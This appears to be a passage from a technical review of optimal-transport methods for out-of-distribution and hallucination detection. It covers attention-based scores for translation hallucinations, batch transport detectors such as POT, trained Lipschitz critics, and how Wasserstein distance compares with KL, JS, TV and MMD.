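Results vary widely between kinds of hallucination, which the average does not show. Some hallucinated translations are fully detached from the source, some are strongly but not completely detached, and some repeat words or phrases. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) repeated the comparison on nearly the same set of translations, using all six decoder layers. The table gives AUROC in percent, with last-layer results from Guerreiro and colleagues and six-layer results from the 2026 study.

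| Type of hallucination | Uniform, last layer | Stored, last layer | Uniform, six layers | Stored, six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully detached | 96.4 | 88.2 | 93.7 | 80.1 |
| Strongly detached | 72.2 | 77.6 | 62.9 | 77.0 |
| Repetitions | 69.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 | 79.0 |

In both studies, the uniform reference works better for fully detached translations, where attention collapses onto a few tokens. The stored examples work better for the other two types, also in both studies, and by a wide margin for repetitions. A system that repeats itself may still spread its attention over much of the source, so its distance from uniform can look ordinary.

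Performance also depends on which layer the attention comes from. In Onyshchuk and colleagues' version of the uniform score, the AUROC for fully detached translations was 58.4% in the first layer, above 93% in the four middle layers and 75.0% in the last. For the other types, the last layer did worse than chance, at 46.1% for strongly detached translations and 37.4% for repetitions, so concentrated attention there was, if anything, a sign of a sound translation. The stored-example score did much better in that layer, at about 72% for strongly detached translations and around 80% for repetitions.

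Guerreiro and colleagues also used the last layer, and their uniform score was well above chance for every type. The difference probably comes from how the two studies define the score. Onyshchuk and colleagues measure the distance to uniform at each output token and then average the distances, while Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention first. Onyshchuk and colleagues also use distance along the sentence as the ground cost, instead of a flat 1.

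Averaging the attention before computing the distance can give a very different score from computing the distance at each step and averaging afterwards. Suppose a model translates a three-token sentence correctly, attending only to the first source token, then only to the second, then only to the third. Its average attention is uniform, so its distance from the uniform reference is 0 if the attention is averaged first. At each step, however, all the attention is on one token, so with the 0–1 cost every step has a distance of 0.67, and so does the average. A hallucinating model that attends to the same token throughout gets 0.67 by both methods, so only averaging the attention first distinguishes it from the correct translation.

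Onyshchuk and colleagues' other measurements fit this explanation. The last layer had the most concentrated attention whether or not the translation was good, but attention moved less during hallucinations. The average W1 distance between consecutive steps was 0.082 for hallucinations and 0.124 for correct translations. A score based on how consistently the system returns to the same source token had an AUROC of 95.7% for fully detached translations, better than either reference in the 2026 study, but was no better than chance for repetitions, at 50.8%.

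Anyone implementing the uniform score from Onyshchuk and colleagues' 2026 paper should check its sign. They write in the method section that low values flag hallucinations, but they measured a higher average for hallucinated translations (0.296) than for correct ones (0.249).

### A fault that leaves no trace in attention

Onyshchuk and colleagues also tried the approach on 1,116 news summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries labeled for factual consistency. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Random guessing would score 50%. With the T5-base model, their detector reached 57.2% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 57.6% on the shorter, more heavily rephrased XSum summaries. MiniCheck, a model trained for this task, reached 69.9% and 74.3%.

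Even 57% is optimistic, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the threshold on the same summaries they used for the evaluation. A simple classifier they trained on the transport measurements from the CNN and Daily Mail set scored 44.2% on XSum, which is below chance.

Their explanation is that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate the meaning of those words. If so, the distance is small because nothing is wrong with the attention, and a better reference wouldn't help. WOOD has the same limit. If an unfamiliar image produces a softmax output like that of a familiar one, no distance computed from the output can separate them.

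### A guess or a store

The table scores three small distributions against each reference. In every row, a higher score means a more abnormal distribution. The last row uses the three stored patterns from above.

| Reference | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest label, 0–1 cost | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Nearest label, dynamic cost | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
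| Uniform, 0–1 cost | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Stored examples | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A fixed reference needs no stored data and takes almost no time to compute, but using one requires an assumption about what abnormal inputs look like. Using labels assumes that unfamiliar inputs make the classifier undecided, and using uniform attention assumes that faults concentrate the attention. If the assumption is right, a fixed reference can outperform a large set of stored examples. At a threshold that caught 90% of fully detached translations, Wass-to-Unif flagged 3.3% of the other translations, while Wass-to-Data flagged 36.6%. If the assumption is wrong for some type of fault, the score can do worse than chance, and the user won't find out without labelled examples of that fault. Training on outliers, as WOOD does, makes the assumption more specific, and the ankle boots are an example of what can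 happen when it is incomplete.

Stored examples are a record of normal behaviour rather than a guess at it, so comparing against them can flag a departure in any direction, including the mirror image that the fixed references miss. Storing attention patterns takes a moderate amount of memory. At an assumed 30 source tokens per sentence, 250,000 patterns take about 7.5 million numbers, less than a third of what KNN needs for CIFAR-10 features. Guerreiro and colleagues found similar trends for Romanian–English and Nepali–English with fewer than 100,000 patterns. But each new translation can require up to 1,000 distance computations, someone has to check that the stored examples are good, and retraining the model means collecting them again. Image classifiers can use less storage and computation by keeping only class prototypes, as in *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution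 Detection*.

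## Scoring against a whole data distribution: batch transport and trained critics

The W1 distance from one input to a whole data set is the average distance to its points, so it can be as low in the empty space between two clusters as at their centres. Two kinds of detector use a full distribution as the reference without scoring by that average. Batch methods transport many test inputs at once, so the inputs have to share the nearby reference mass. Critic methods learn the dual function in advance and then apply it to one input at a time.

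### POT, step by step

*Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces POT, a post-hoc detector that scores a batch of m test inputs together. The default batch size is 512. POT works as follows:

1. Compute each class's prototype μ_c and weight it by the class's share of the training data.
2. Compute the features f_1, …, f_m of the test inputs and give each a weight of 1/m.
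3. Use the Euclidean distance ‖μ_c − f_j‖ as the ground cost.
4. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm to get a plan π, where π_cj is the mass that moves from prototype c to input j.
5. Add up each input's share of the cost: T_j = Σ_c π_cj ‖μ_c − f_j‖.
6. Make one virtual outlier per class. Start at the prototype and go through the batch mean M and out the other side: v_c = μ_c + ω(M − μ_c), with ω > 1.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the virtual outliers in place of the prototypes, which gives T*_j.
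8. The score is T_j − T*_j. A high score means OOD.

Without Sinkhorn's smoothing, the T_j would add up to the W1 distance between the prototypes and the batch. Using prototypes keeps the problem small. With 100 classes, a batch of 512 needs 51,200 distances, while using all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images would need 25.6 million. The published formulas do not divide f by its length.

The virtual outliers are meant for OOD inputs that lie close to the ID data. They rely on the batch mean, which shifts towards any OOD inputs in the batch. Suppose there is only one class, with its prototype at 0, and the batch contains ID inputs at −4, 2 and 2 and OOD inputs at 3, 3 and 6. The batch mean is 2, so ω = 2 puts the virtual outlier at 4. With one class there is only one transport plan, and each cost is a distance divided by six. The table leaves out the division by six.

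| Input | Distance to prototype | Distance to virtual outlier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 (ID) | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 2 (ID, two inputs) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (OOD, two inputs) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 (OOD) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The distance to the prototype alone ranks the ID input at −4 as more unusual than the OOD inputs at 3, but the difference ranks every OOD input above every ID input.

The virtual outlier lands exactly on the mean of the OOD inputs here because they make up half the batch and ω is 2. If their share is s, and the ID inputs average to the prototype, the virtual outlier lands a fraction ωs of the way from the prototype to the OOD mean. The best ω therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are. POT's ω and smoothing strength were tuned on validation sets that included OOD images, with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD images for ImageNet.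 A deployed system might see one OOD input in a thousand, and an ω tuned on half-and-half data would then leave the virtual outliers almost where a batch with no OOD inputs would put them.

This placement can fail. With two equally common classes and no OOD inputs, the batch mean is about halfway between the prototypes, so ω = 2 puts each virtual outlier on the other class's prototype. T and T* are then equal, and every input scores zero.

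### Results with batches of 512

The CIFAR-100 results below are percentages averaged over three trained ResNet-18 networks. NAC-UE scores how typical an input's neuron activations are, and DDE estimates a divergence between the test inputs and the ID data.

| Score | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 58.5 | 77.8 | 54.8 | 80.2 |
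| Energy | 56.5 | 79.8 | 55.8 | 80.8 |
| GEN | 57.0 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 81.3 |
| KNN | 53.6 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 80.2 |
| NAC-UE | 40.0 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| DDE | 23.2 | 95.1 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| POT without training data | 21.3 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 84.8 |
| POT | 14.4 | 96.7 | 44.3 | 86.5 |

The version without training data uses the last layer's weight vectors as prototypes, and it loses surprisingly little.

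These gains are large, but the methods don't all use the same information. MSP, energy, GEN and KNN score each input alone, while POT also uses 511 other test inputs. DDE also compares the test inputs as a group with the ID data, and POT and DDE are far ahead of the rest on the far-OOD sets. Part of POT's advantage therefore probably comes from having access to the test distribution, regardless of how it makes the comparison. A useful control would be the distance to the nearest prototype minus the distance to the nearest virtual outlier, which uses the batch mean but no transport.

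In the full ImageNet tables of *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, POT has the best average AUROC on both networks. With a ViT-B/16 transformer, it scored 96.8% on the far sets and 84.0% on the near sets, while the best competitors reached 93.1% and 80.0%. With a ResNet-50, its lead was smaller, at 96.2% against 95.8% on the far sets and 80.8% against 78.2% on the near sets. On NINCO, one of the near sets, POT scored only 78.1% with the ResNet-50, below even MSP at 80.0%.

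Adding virtual outliers cut POT's FPR95 from 9.1% to 0.9% in one example and from 34.5% to 0.7% in another. Both examples must come from far-OOD sets, because POT's FPR95 was above 40% on each near-OOD set for CIFAR-100 and averaged 60% over the two for ImageNet, which rules out a value near 1% on either. The examples therefore don't show whether virtual outliers help catch OOD inputs close to the ID data, which is their purpose.

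### Typical inputs with a positive cost

A transport plan has to use all the mass of every prototype, even if the batch contains no input from that prototype's class, so typical inputs can have a positive transport cost. The examples here follow from the definition of transport and leave out the virtual outliers.

With batch transport, the same input can be acceptable in one batch and suspicious in another. For example, two equally weighted prototypes sit at 0 and 10, and a batch has test points at 0, 0, 0 and 10. Every test point lies exactly on a prototype and has a mass of 0.25. The three points at 0 need a total mass of 0.75, but the prototype there supplies only 0.5. The missing 0.25 has to travel from the prototype at 10, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Sinkhorn's algorithm treats identical points alike, so with weak smoothing each point at 0 contributes about 0.83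 to this distance, while the point at 10 contributes almost nothing. If the batch were 0, 0, 10 and 10, all four contributions would be zero.

The ranking can also be wrong. If an unusual test point at 12 replaces the one at 10, the new point receives its mass from the prototype at 10, at a transport cost of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The three typical points still have a transport cost of 0.83 each, so the detector ranks them as more unusual than the only unusual point in the batch.

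Benchmarks partly hide this problem. POT's tests split the test set into random batches, so the classes are about equally common on average. Still, if half of a 512-image CIFAR-100 batch is ID, about 8 of the 100 classes will be missing by chance. A camera that mostly records cars would produce a much larger mismatch.

When there are more classes than inputs, each input must receive some mass from classes other than its own. With 1,000 equally weighted ImageNet classes and a batch of 512, a prototype can supply at most 51% of the mass that one input needs, so at least 49% comes from other classes, even for an image that sits exactly on its prototype. With a batch of 32, that share rises to at least 97%. POT still had an average AUROC of 93.2% on ImageNet at that batch size, slightly above NAC-UE's 93.1%. The unavoidable transport cost evidently does little harm when it is about equal for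 all inputs.

A batch of one is useless, however. The batch mean is then the input itself, and each virtual outlier lies ω − 1 times as far from the input as the matching prototype does. If the virtual outliers keep the class weights, T* = (ω − 1)T and the score is

T − T* = (2 − ω)T

For ω = 2, this is zero for every input. For any larger ω, inputs farther from the prototypes get lower OOD scores, so the ranking is backwards.

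If the prototypes' mass didn't all have to be used, the forced transport costs would disappear. Each input would draw all its mass from its nearest prototype, and T would be an ordinary nearest-prototype distance that needs no batch. "Unbalanced" transport is a compromise that allows some departure from the prototype weights but penalizes it. In POT, each T_j also contains a factor of 1/m, so a half-full final batch gets scores about twice as high. Multiplying the scores by m fixes this.

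### Scoring the plan instead of the cost

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, use the plan itself. They transport the whole training set to the test inputs, with cosine distance as the ground cost. For test input j, let s_ij be the share of its mass that comes from training example i. The score is the entropy of these shares:

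H_j = −Σ_i s_ij log s_ij

A high score marks an input as OOD, because a familiar input should draw most of its mass from a few similar training examples, while an unfamiliar one should draw from many. With four training examples, shares of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give an entropy of 0.17, and equal shares give 1.39.

This score needs Sinkhorn's smoothing, which only saves time when computing W1. Suppose there are five equally weighted training examples per test input. Some exact optimal plan then assigns exactly five examples to every input, so every input's entropy is log 5. With very strong smoothing, every input draws equally from all N training examples, so every entropy is log N. Only moderate smoothing separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues set the smoothing strength to 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how they trained the network.

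The entropy also ignores how far away the training data are overall. In the Sinkhorn plan, s_ij is proportional to u_i exp(−d_ij/ε), so adding the same amount to all of one input's distances changes nothing. If the u_i are equal, distances of (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5, 1.5) give identical shares. Softmax has a similar weakness because it depends only on the gaps between logits. An input far from everything but somewhat closer to one class can get a low entropy and be mistaken for in-distribution. POT's transport cost would include the extra distance.

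The score still did well on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. With ordinary training, its FPR95 was 2.4% on SVHN, compared with 61.0% for KNN, and 57.2% on Places365, compared with 79.0% for KNN. On the harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 80.6%, compared with 76.9% for KNN. With supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, its AUROC on that test was 84.2%, compared with 70.1% for KNN.

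By default, these tests gave the detector the full test set at once. When Feng and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test into smaller groups, the entropy score beat SSD, a Mahalanobis-based score whose results don't depend on the group, once each group had more than 32 inputs. Memory is also a limit, because transport from 50,000 training images to 20,000 test images involves a billion distances, which take up about 4 GB at the usual precision.

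### Transport between images and label texts

*OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the class names as the reference. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, represents both in the same space, so a text such as "a photo of a jay" can stand in for photographs of jays. OT-DETECTOR transports a batch of images to the label texts. Each image's score is a weighted sum of the largest mass it sends to any one label and one minus its share of the transport cost. Here a high score means in-distribution. The detector also makes 256 random crops of each image and combines up to 20 that most clearly support the predicted label.

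On ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 23.7%, against 25.4% for NegLabel, which compares images with thousands of unrelated words as well as the class names. However, Liu, Tang and colleagues chose the weight between the two quantities separately for each OOD set, which a user couldn't do without knowing what kind of OOD input to expect. In their results, the best single weight for all four sets gives an average FPR95 of 24.8% and an AUROC of 94.2%, the same AUROC as NegLabel.

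The results also depend strongly on the batch size. MCM, in the table, is a simple CLIP-based score that uses a softmax over the class labels.

| Images scored together | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 60.4 | 86.6 |
| 128 | 42.8 | 90.3 |
| 512 | 36.2 | 91.8 |
| 2,048 | 29.0 | 93.2 |
| Whole test set | 23.7 | 94.5 |
| One at a time, MCM | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| One at a time, NegLabel | 25.4 | 94.2 |

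At 128 images per batch, the transport score is no better than MCM, and it outperforms NegLabel only when given the whole test set. The paper states that the method cannot score individual inputs in real time.

### Training a critic

A trained critic can score a single input without a batch. The critic is a network trained to maximize the difference between its mean values under the ID data P and a second distribution Q, so that it approximates the dual function ψ. Its output ψ(x) is the score of x, and in what follows a high score means ID. Scoring takes one pass through the network and no stored data, but someone has to choose Q, and training has to keep the network 1-Lipschitz.

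The original Wasserstein GAN enforced the Lipschitz constraint by weight clipping, which resets every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. This limits how steep the network can be, but to an unknown constant K instead of 1. Its inventors called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, as quoted in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018). A wide clipping range slows training, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish.

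A gradient penalty is gentler. Training subtracts the following term from the gap:

λ · average of (‖∇ψ(x)‖ − 1)²

The usual value of λ is 10. The average runs over random points on straight lines between ID examples and examples from Q. The penalty pushes the slope towards 1 at those points, but the network can still break the constraint there. The penalty has no direct effect at other points.

Other networks satisfy the constraint by construction. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances. The activation function, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups, for example turning (3, 1) into (1, 3). Sorting two vectors never moves them farther apart, so neither a single layer nor the whole network can increase the distance between two inputs. This works well for fully connected layers but is harder for convolutions.

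### Two early critics

In a Wasserstein GAN, Q is the output of an image generator that trains alongside the critic. Haloui and colleagues tested whether the trained critic could detect anomalies. They flagged any input for which the critic's output fell outside the range seen on the training data. This looked promising on two-dimensional points from seven clusters but failed on handwritten digits, where a critic trained on the digits 1 to 9 could not separate zeros from the rest.

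They suspected that the high dimension of the images was the cause, 784 pixels against 2 coordinates. A more basic problem is that the generator is trained to make Q equal to P. If it succeeds, the gap is zero for every ψ, so any 1-Lipschitz function is optimal, including a constant. The critic therefore has less to learn as the generator improves. Haloui and colleagues got better results by dropping the critic and measuring how well the generator could reproduce an input.

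In *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019) replaced the generator with a fixed corruption. For images, Q consists of training images cut into 4 × 4 patches, with the patches shuffled. Their Lipschitz Anomaly Discriminator (LAD) uses the gradient penalty. They trained it on one digit at a time and treated the other nine digits as anomalies.

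With clean training data, LAD had a mean AUROC of 94.0%, compared with 96.5% for a convolutional autoencoder, a network that flags images it reconstructs badly. When 10% of the training images were wrong digits, LAD's mean AUROC fell to 90.1% and the autoencoder's to 83.2%. LAD also ranked an all-black image as more anomalous than every test image, while the autoencoder ranked it as more normal than most of them, because black images are easy to reconstruct.

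The resistance to contaminated data has a simple explanation in one case. Suppose a share γ of the training data really comes from Q. The gap then becomes

mean under (1 − γ)P + γQ − mean under Q = (1 − γ)(mean under P − mean under Q)

Contamination shrinks the gap by the same factor for every ψ, so the best ψ stays the same. This argument doesn't fully cover the experiment, because the contaminants there were other digits rather than shuffled patches.

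On CIFAR-10, LAD's mean AUROC was 56.5%, close to chance, and its AUROC on birds was 41.1%. Combining LAD with an autoencoder raised the mean to 63.5%, slightly above the best competitor's 61.8%.

### Far from the training data

Training constrains a critic's values where P and Q have mass, but its values elsewhere can be almost arbitrary. For example, if all the ID data are at 0 and all the outliers are at 1, the 1-Lipschitz function ψ(x) = −x has a gap of 0 − (−1) = 1. That equals the W1 distance, so ψ is an optimal critic. But ψ(−5) = 5, so an input at −5 gets a more normal score than the ID data.

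The function −|x| is also optimal here and gives the point −5 a sensible score of −5. Training doesn't favor it, though, because the two functions are equal everywhere from 0 to 1. Among the optimal critics with ψ(0) = 0, the value at −5 can range from −5 to 5. A gradient penalty doesn't help, because it samples only points between 0 and 1.

Tong and colleagues prove that points far enough from the data score lower than all the data. Their proof covers almost every point of the anomaly distribution that the critic trains against, but −5 isn't one of those points. They also describe the critic for a single training example as a peak that falls away in every direction, but −x is a counterexample.

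Adding outliers on the other side only partly helps. If half of them are at −1 and half at 1, every optimal critic with ψ(0) = 0 has the value −1 at both points, but it can rise again to the left of −1 and reach 3 at −5. The outliers therefore have to cover the whole region where inputs could occur.

Even with full coverage, a rare ID class can still score low. Suppose 90% of the ID data lie at 0 and 10% at 10, with outliers spread evenly from −5 to 15. On a line, the best ψ rises wherever Q has more mass to the left than P does, and falls wherever it has less. Here it rises until 0 and then falls, so ψ(x) = −|x|. The rare ID class at 10 scores −10, lower than three quarters of the outliers and lower than the empty midpoint at 5, which scores −5. The cause is the same as in batch transport: W1 requires the masses to balance, and there is more outlier mass than ID mass near 10.

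### Learning a signed distance

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, address both problems. Their network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, and its negative examples are meant to fill the space around the data. For an input with label y, which is 1 for ID data and −1 for negatives, the loss is

λ max(0, m − yψ(x)) − yψ(x)

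The last term is the usual critic objective. The first penalises the network unless ψ is at least m on ID data and at most −m on negatives, where m is a small margin.

If the signs are right everywhere and m is negligible, the Lipschitz condition limits each score by the point's distance from the boundary of the data. An ID point at distance d can score at most d, because ψ is at most zero just outside the boundary, and a negative at distance d can score no lower than −d, because ψ is at least zero just inside it. The last term of the loss pushes scores to these limits, so ψ becomes the signed distance to the boundary. In the example with the rare class, the scores at 0 and 10 would both be about 0, and the midpoint would score −5.

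Filling the space with negatives is the difficult part, because almost no random image lies near a real one. Béthune and colleagues start with uniform noise and move each negative towards the current boundary by following the network's gradient. A random step size spreads the negatives along the path from the noise to the boundary. Training alternates between updating the network and making new negatives.

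The Lipschitz constraint also gives a guarantee against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to fool the network. A change of Euclidean length r can move the score by at most r, so an attacker must change an input that scores −0.5 by at least 0.5 to bring its score to 0. The certified AUROC counts a pair of inputs as correctly ranked only if the ID score is higher by more than 2r, which allows for an attack on each input. (The printed formula shifts the ID scores in the wrong direction.) No attack of length r can push the AUROC below this value, and computing it doesn't require running any attacks.

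The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent, over ten one-class tasks for each dataset. The comparison method, Deep SVDD, learns a small sphere around the normal data and has no certificate.

| Attack length | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| Deep SVDD, no attack | 94.8 | 64.8 |

The lengths measure the change to the whole image, so on a 28 × 28 image, 16/255 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.6 of one grey level. The guarantee therefore covers only faint changes. On CIFAR-10, the network detects OOD images poorly even without such changes. Its AUROC barely exceeded 55% when it trained on cats and treated dogs as OOD. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean distance between pixels, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.

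A critic on penultimate features might avoid that problem, since distances there reflect content better. All three critic studies used raw inputs, so they don't test this. Negatives still couldn't densely fill a 512-dimensional space, and the certificate would cover changes to the features, not to the pixels. Extending it to pixels would require a bound on how much the feature network can magnify a change.

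A network can also learn a transport cost directly. Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, transport a data set to itself, which would normally have zero cost because every point could keep its mass. They assign a high cost to keeping mass at a point or moving it to the point's k nearest neighbours. Mass from a point in a dense region can move just beyond those neighbours, while mass from an isolated point has to move far away, which gives that point a higher cost. The ground cost is usually the squared distance, so the total isn't W1. A regression model then learns to predict the resulting score from the input, so new inputs can be scored one at a time without solving another transport problem. A tight cluster of anomalies could still get low scores if it has more than k members, because mass can move between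 them at low cost.

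## What the theory guarantees, and how W1 compares with statistical distances

W1 gives a useful number even when two distributions have no points in common, which is the usual argument for using it in a detector instead of other distances. This is mostly an advantage for comparing whole distributions, but many detectors score one input at a time. Derivations and worked numbers below that name no source follow from the definitions.

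| Distance between P and Q | Definition | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ p log(p/q) | Probabilities or densities, with q > 0 wherever p > 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M is the average of P and Q | Probabilities or densities |
| Total variation (TV) | The largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any one event | No notion of distance between points |
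| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | The largest difference in mean over a set of smooth functions | A kernel k(x, y), which says how similar two points are |
| W1 | The largest difference in mean over 1-Lipschitz functions | A ground distance |
| Mahalanobis | √[(μ_P − μ_Q)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_Q)] | Two means and one invertible covariance matrix |

TV, MMD and W1 can each be written as the largest difference in a function's mean between two distributions, and they differ only in which functions are allowed (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009, *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*). Allowing every function with values between −1 and 1, however abruptly it jumps, gives TV, up to a factor of two.

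### Two parallel lines

The standard example of distributions that don't overlap comes from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). P is spread evenly over a vertical line segment of length 1, and Q is the same distribution moved sideways by θ. The table also includes MMD with the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is not in the original example.

| Shift θ | W1 | MMD | TV | JS | KL |
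| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 10 | 10 | 1.36 | 1 | 0.69 | infinite |

TV, JS and KL jump as soon as the lines separate and then stay the same. (The JS value is log 2. The definition printed in *Wasserstein GAN* omits the two factors of 1/2, which would double it.) MMD rises at first but levels off once the shift is large compared with the width of the kernel. The Mahalanobis distance is undefined for any θ above zero, because neither segment has any sideways spread, so S has no inverse.

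Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a signal for training image generators. In their example, moving the generator's line a little closer reduces W1, while the other three measures don't show which way to move it. A post-hoc detector doesn't train anything, so this advantage doesn't apply to it.

### W1 is at most the diameter times TV

Suppose no two points of the space are more than D apart. Then

W1(P, Q) ≤ D · TV(P, Q)

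To prove this, take the transport plan (coupling) that leaves as much mass as possible where it is. As with the 0–1 cost, the mass that has to move equals TV, and none of it travels farther than D, so the plan's cost is at most D · TV. W1 is the minimum cost over all plans, so W1 ≤ D · TV. Jacobs (2024) proves the finite case with the same coupling in *Drawing with Distance*. The proof also works for continuous distributions, because TV is always the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two coupled points differ (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*).

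For the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) on the points 0, 1 and 2, D is 2 and TV is 0.3. The bound is 0.6, which equals W1, so no smaller constant would work in general.

A bound in the other direction exists only if different points can't be arbitrarily close. If they are at least d_min apart, all the mass that moves travels at least that far, so W1 ≥ d_min · TV. The parallel lines have no such minimum, so their W1 can shrink towards zero while TV stays at 1.

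### A few far points

Gibbs and Su give an example in which W1 is too sensitive. A distribution has mass (n − 1)/n at 0 and the remaining 1/n at the point n. As n grows, nearly all the mass is at 0, but the W1 distance to a distribution entirely at 0 is always n × 1/n = 1. The total variation distance between them is 1/n, which tends to zero.

Normalising the features limits this effect. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, or √2 if no coordinate is negative, so moving a share s of the data can change W1 by at most 2s.

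Outliers in the training data can distort the Mahalanobis distance more than W1. If one of 1,000 training values with mean 0 and variance 1 is replaced with 100, the variance rises to about 11. An input at 4 is then about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean instead of 4, and a detector would probably accept it. The average distance from any input to the data changes by only about 0.1.

### How many samples W1 needs

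P and Q are usually known only through samples. Even when P and Q are identical, two samples differ, so their W1 distance is positive. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, study how quickly this error shrinks as the samples grow. For a distribution with a density in d > 2 dimensions, the W1 distance between the distribution and a sample of n points decreases as n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as many points, which is 8 times in three dimensions and about 10^154 times in 512.

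If features were distributed uniformly over the unit sphere in 512 dimensions and we drew two samples of 10,000 points each, a point's nearest neighbour in the other sample would typically be about 1.3 away. W1 between the samples would therefore be at least about 1.3, although the true W1 between their distributions is 0 and no two points on the sphere can be more than 2 apart.

Real features have more structure, and Weed and Bach show that structure helps in two ways. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension determines the rate. At 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples, which is still impractical. If the data are clustered, the error falls faster at first. For data in m balls of radius Δ, in units where the whole space has diameter 1, the average error is at most 12√(m/n) as long as n ≤ m/(2Δ)². With ten clusters of radius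 0.01, this faster rate holds up to 25,000 samples, where the bound is 0.24. With a radius of 0.05, it holds only up to 1,000 samples, where the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the diameter. Their lower bound holds however the n points are chosen, so replacing a training set with well-chosen representatives can't avoid the slow rate.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that estimating MMD with a bounded kernel has an error of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. But the MMD itself can shrink as the dimension grows. In one of their examples, two Gaussians differ by 1 in every coordinate, so they get farther apart in higher dimensions. With a kernel of fixed width, their formula gives an MMD of 0.29 in one dimension and 0.0004 in twenty. With 250 samples, an error of 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 would be much larger than the second value. A wider kernel helps, but the user has to choose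 the width.

TV is even harder to estimate from samples. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a point, so the TV between them is 1 and the JS is log 2, however large the samples are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues report that estimates of KL can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions.

| Distance | Is it a metric? | Distributions with no shared points | A share s of the mass moves far away | Error from n samples |
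| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W1 | Yes | Grows with the gap | Grows with how far it moves | n^(−1/d) for d > 2 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Yes | Grows, then levels off | Changes by at most 1.41s | n^(−1/2) |
| TV | Yes | Always 1 | Changes by at most s | Sample value doesn't converge |
| JS | Its square root is | Always log 2 | At most s log 2 from the original | Sample value doesn't converge |
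| KL | No | Infinite | Can become infinite | Can be arbitrarily slow |
| Mahalanobis | Only between means, with S fixed | Depends on the means and S | Shifts the mean and inflates S | n^(−1/2), with n well above d |

### When one side is a single input

If a detector treats each input as a single point and the training distribution is continuous, KL is infinite, JS is log 2 and TV is 1 for every input, so none of them can rank inputs. W1 can, because its value varies with the input. But that value is just the average distance from the input to the training data, which doesn't distinguish the empty middle between two clusters from their centres.

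MMD is better than W1 at detecting points in the gap between clusters. With half the data at −1, half at 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5, the MMD from a single point to the data is 1.11 at the midpoint and 0.71 at either cluster. A nearby training point raises the average similarity a lot, while a distant one hardly lowers it, so the score works much like a density estimate.

The slow n^(−1/d) rate doesn't apply to a single input either. An average over n stored distances has a standard error of at most D/(2√n), or about 0.003 for 50,000 non-negative unit vectors. OTOD's fixed references require no estimation, but they don't depend on the training data, so familiar inputs may not be close to them.

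Softmax gives every class a positive probability, so missing overlap is never a problem. The KL divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution is finite and equals log K minus the prediction's entropy.

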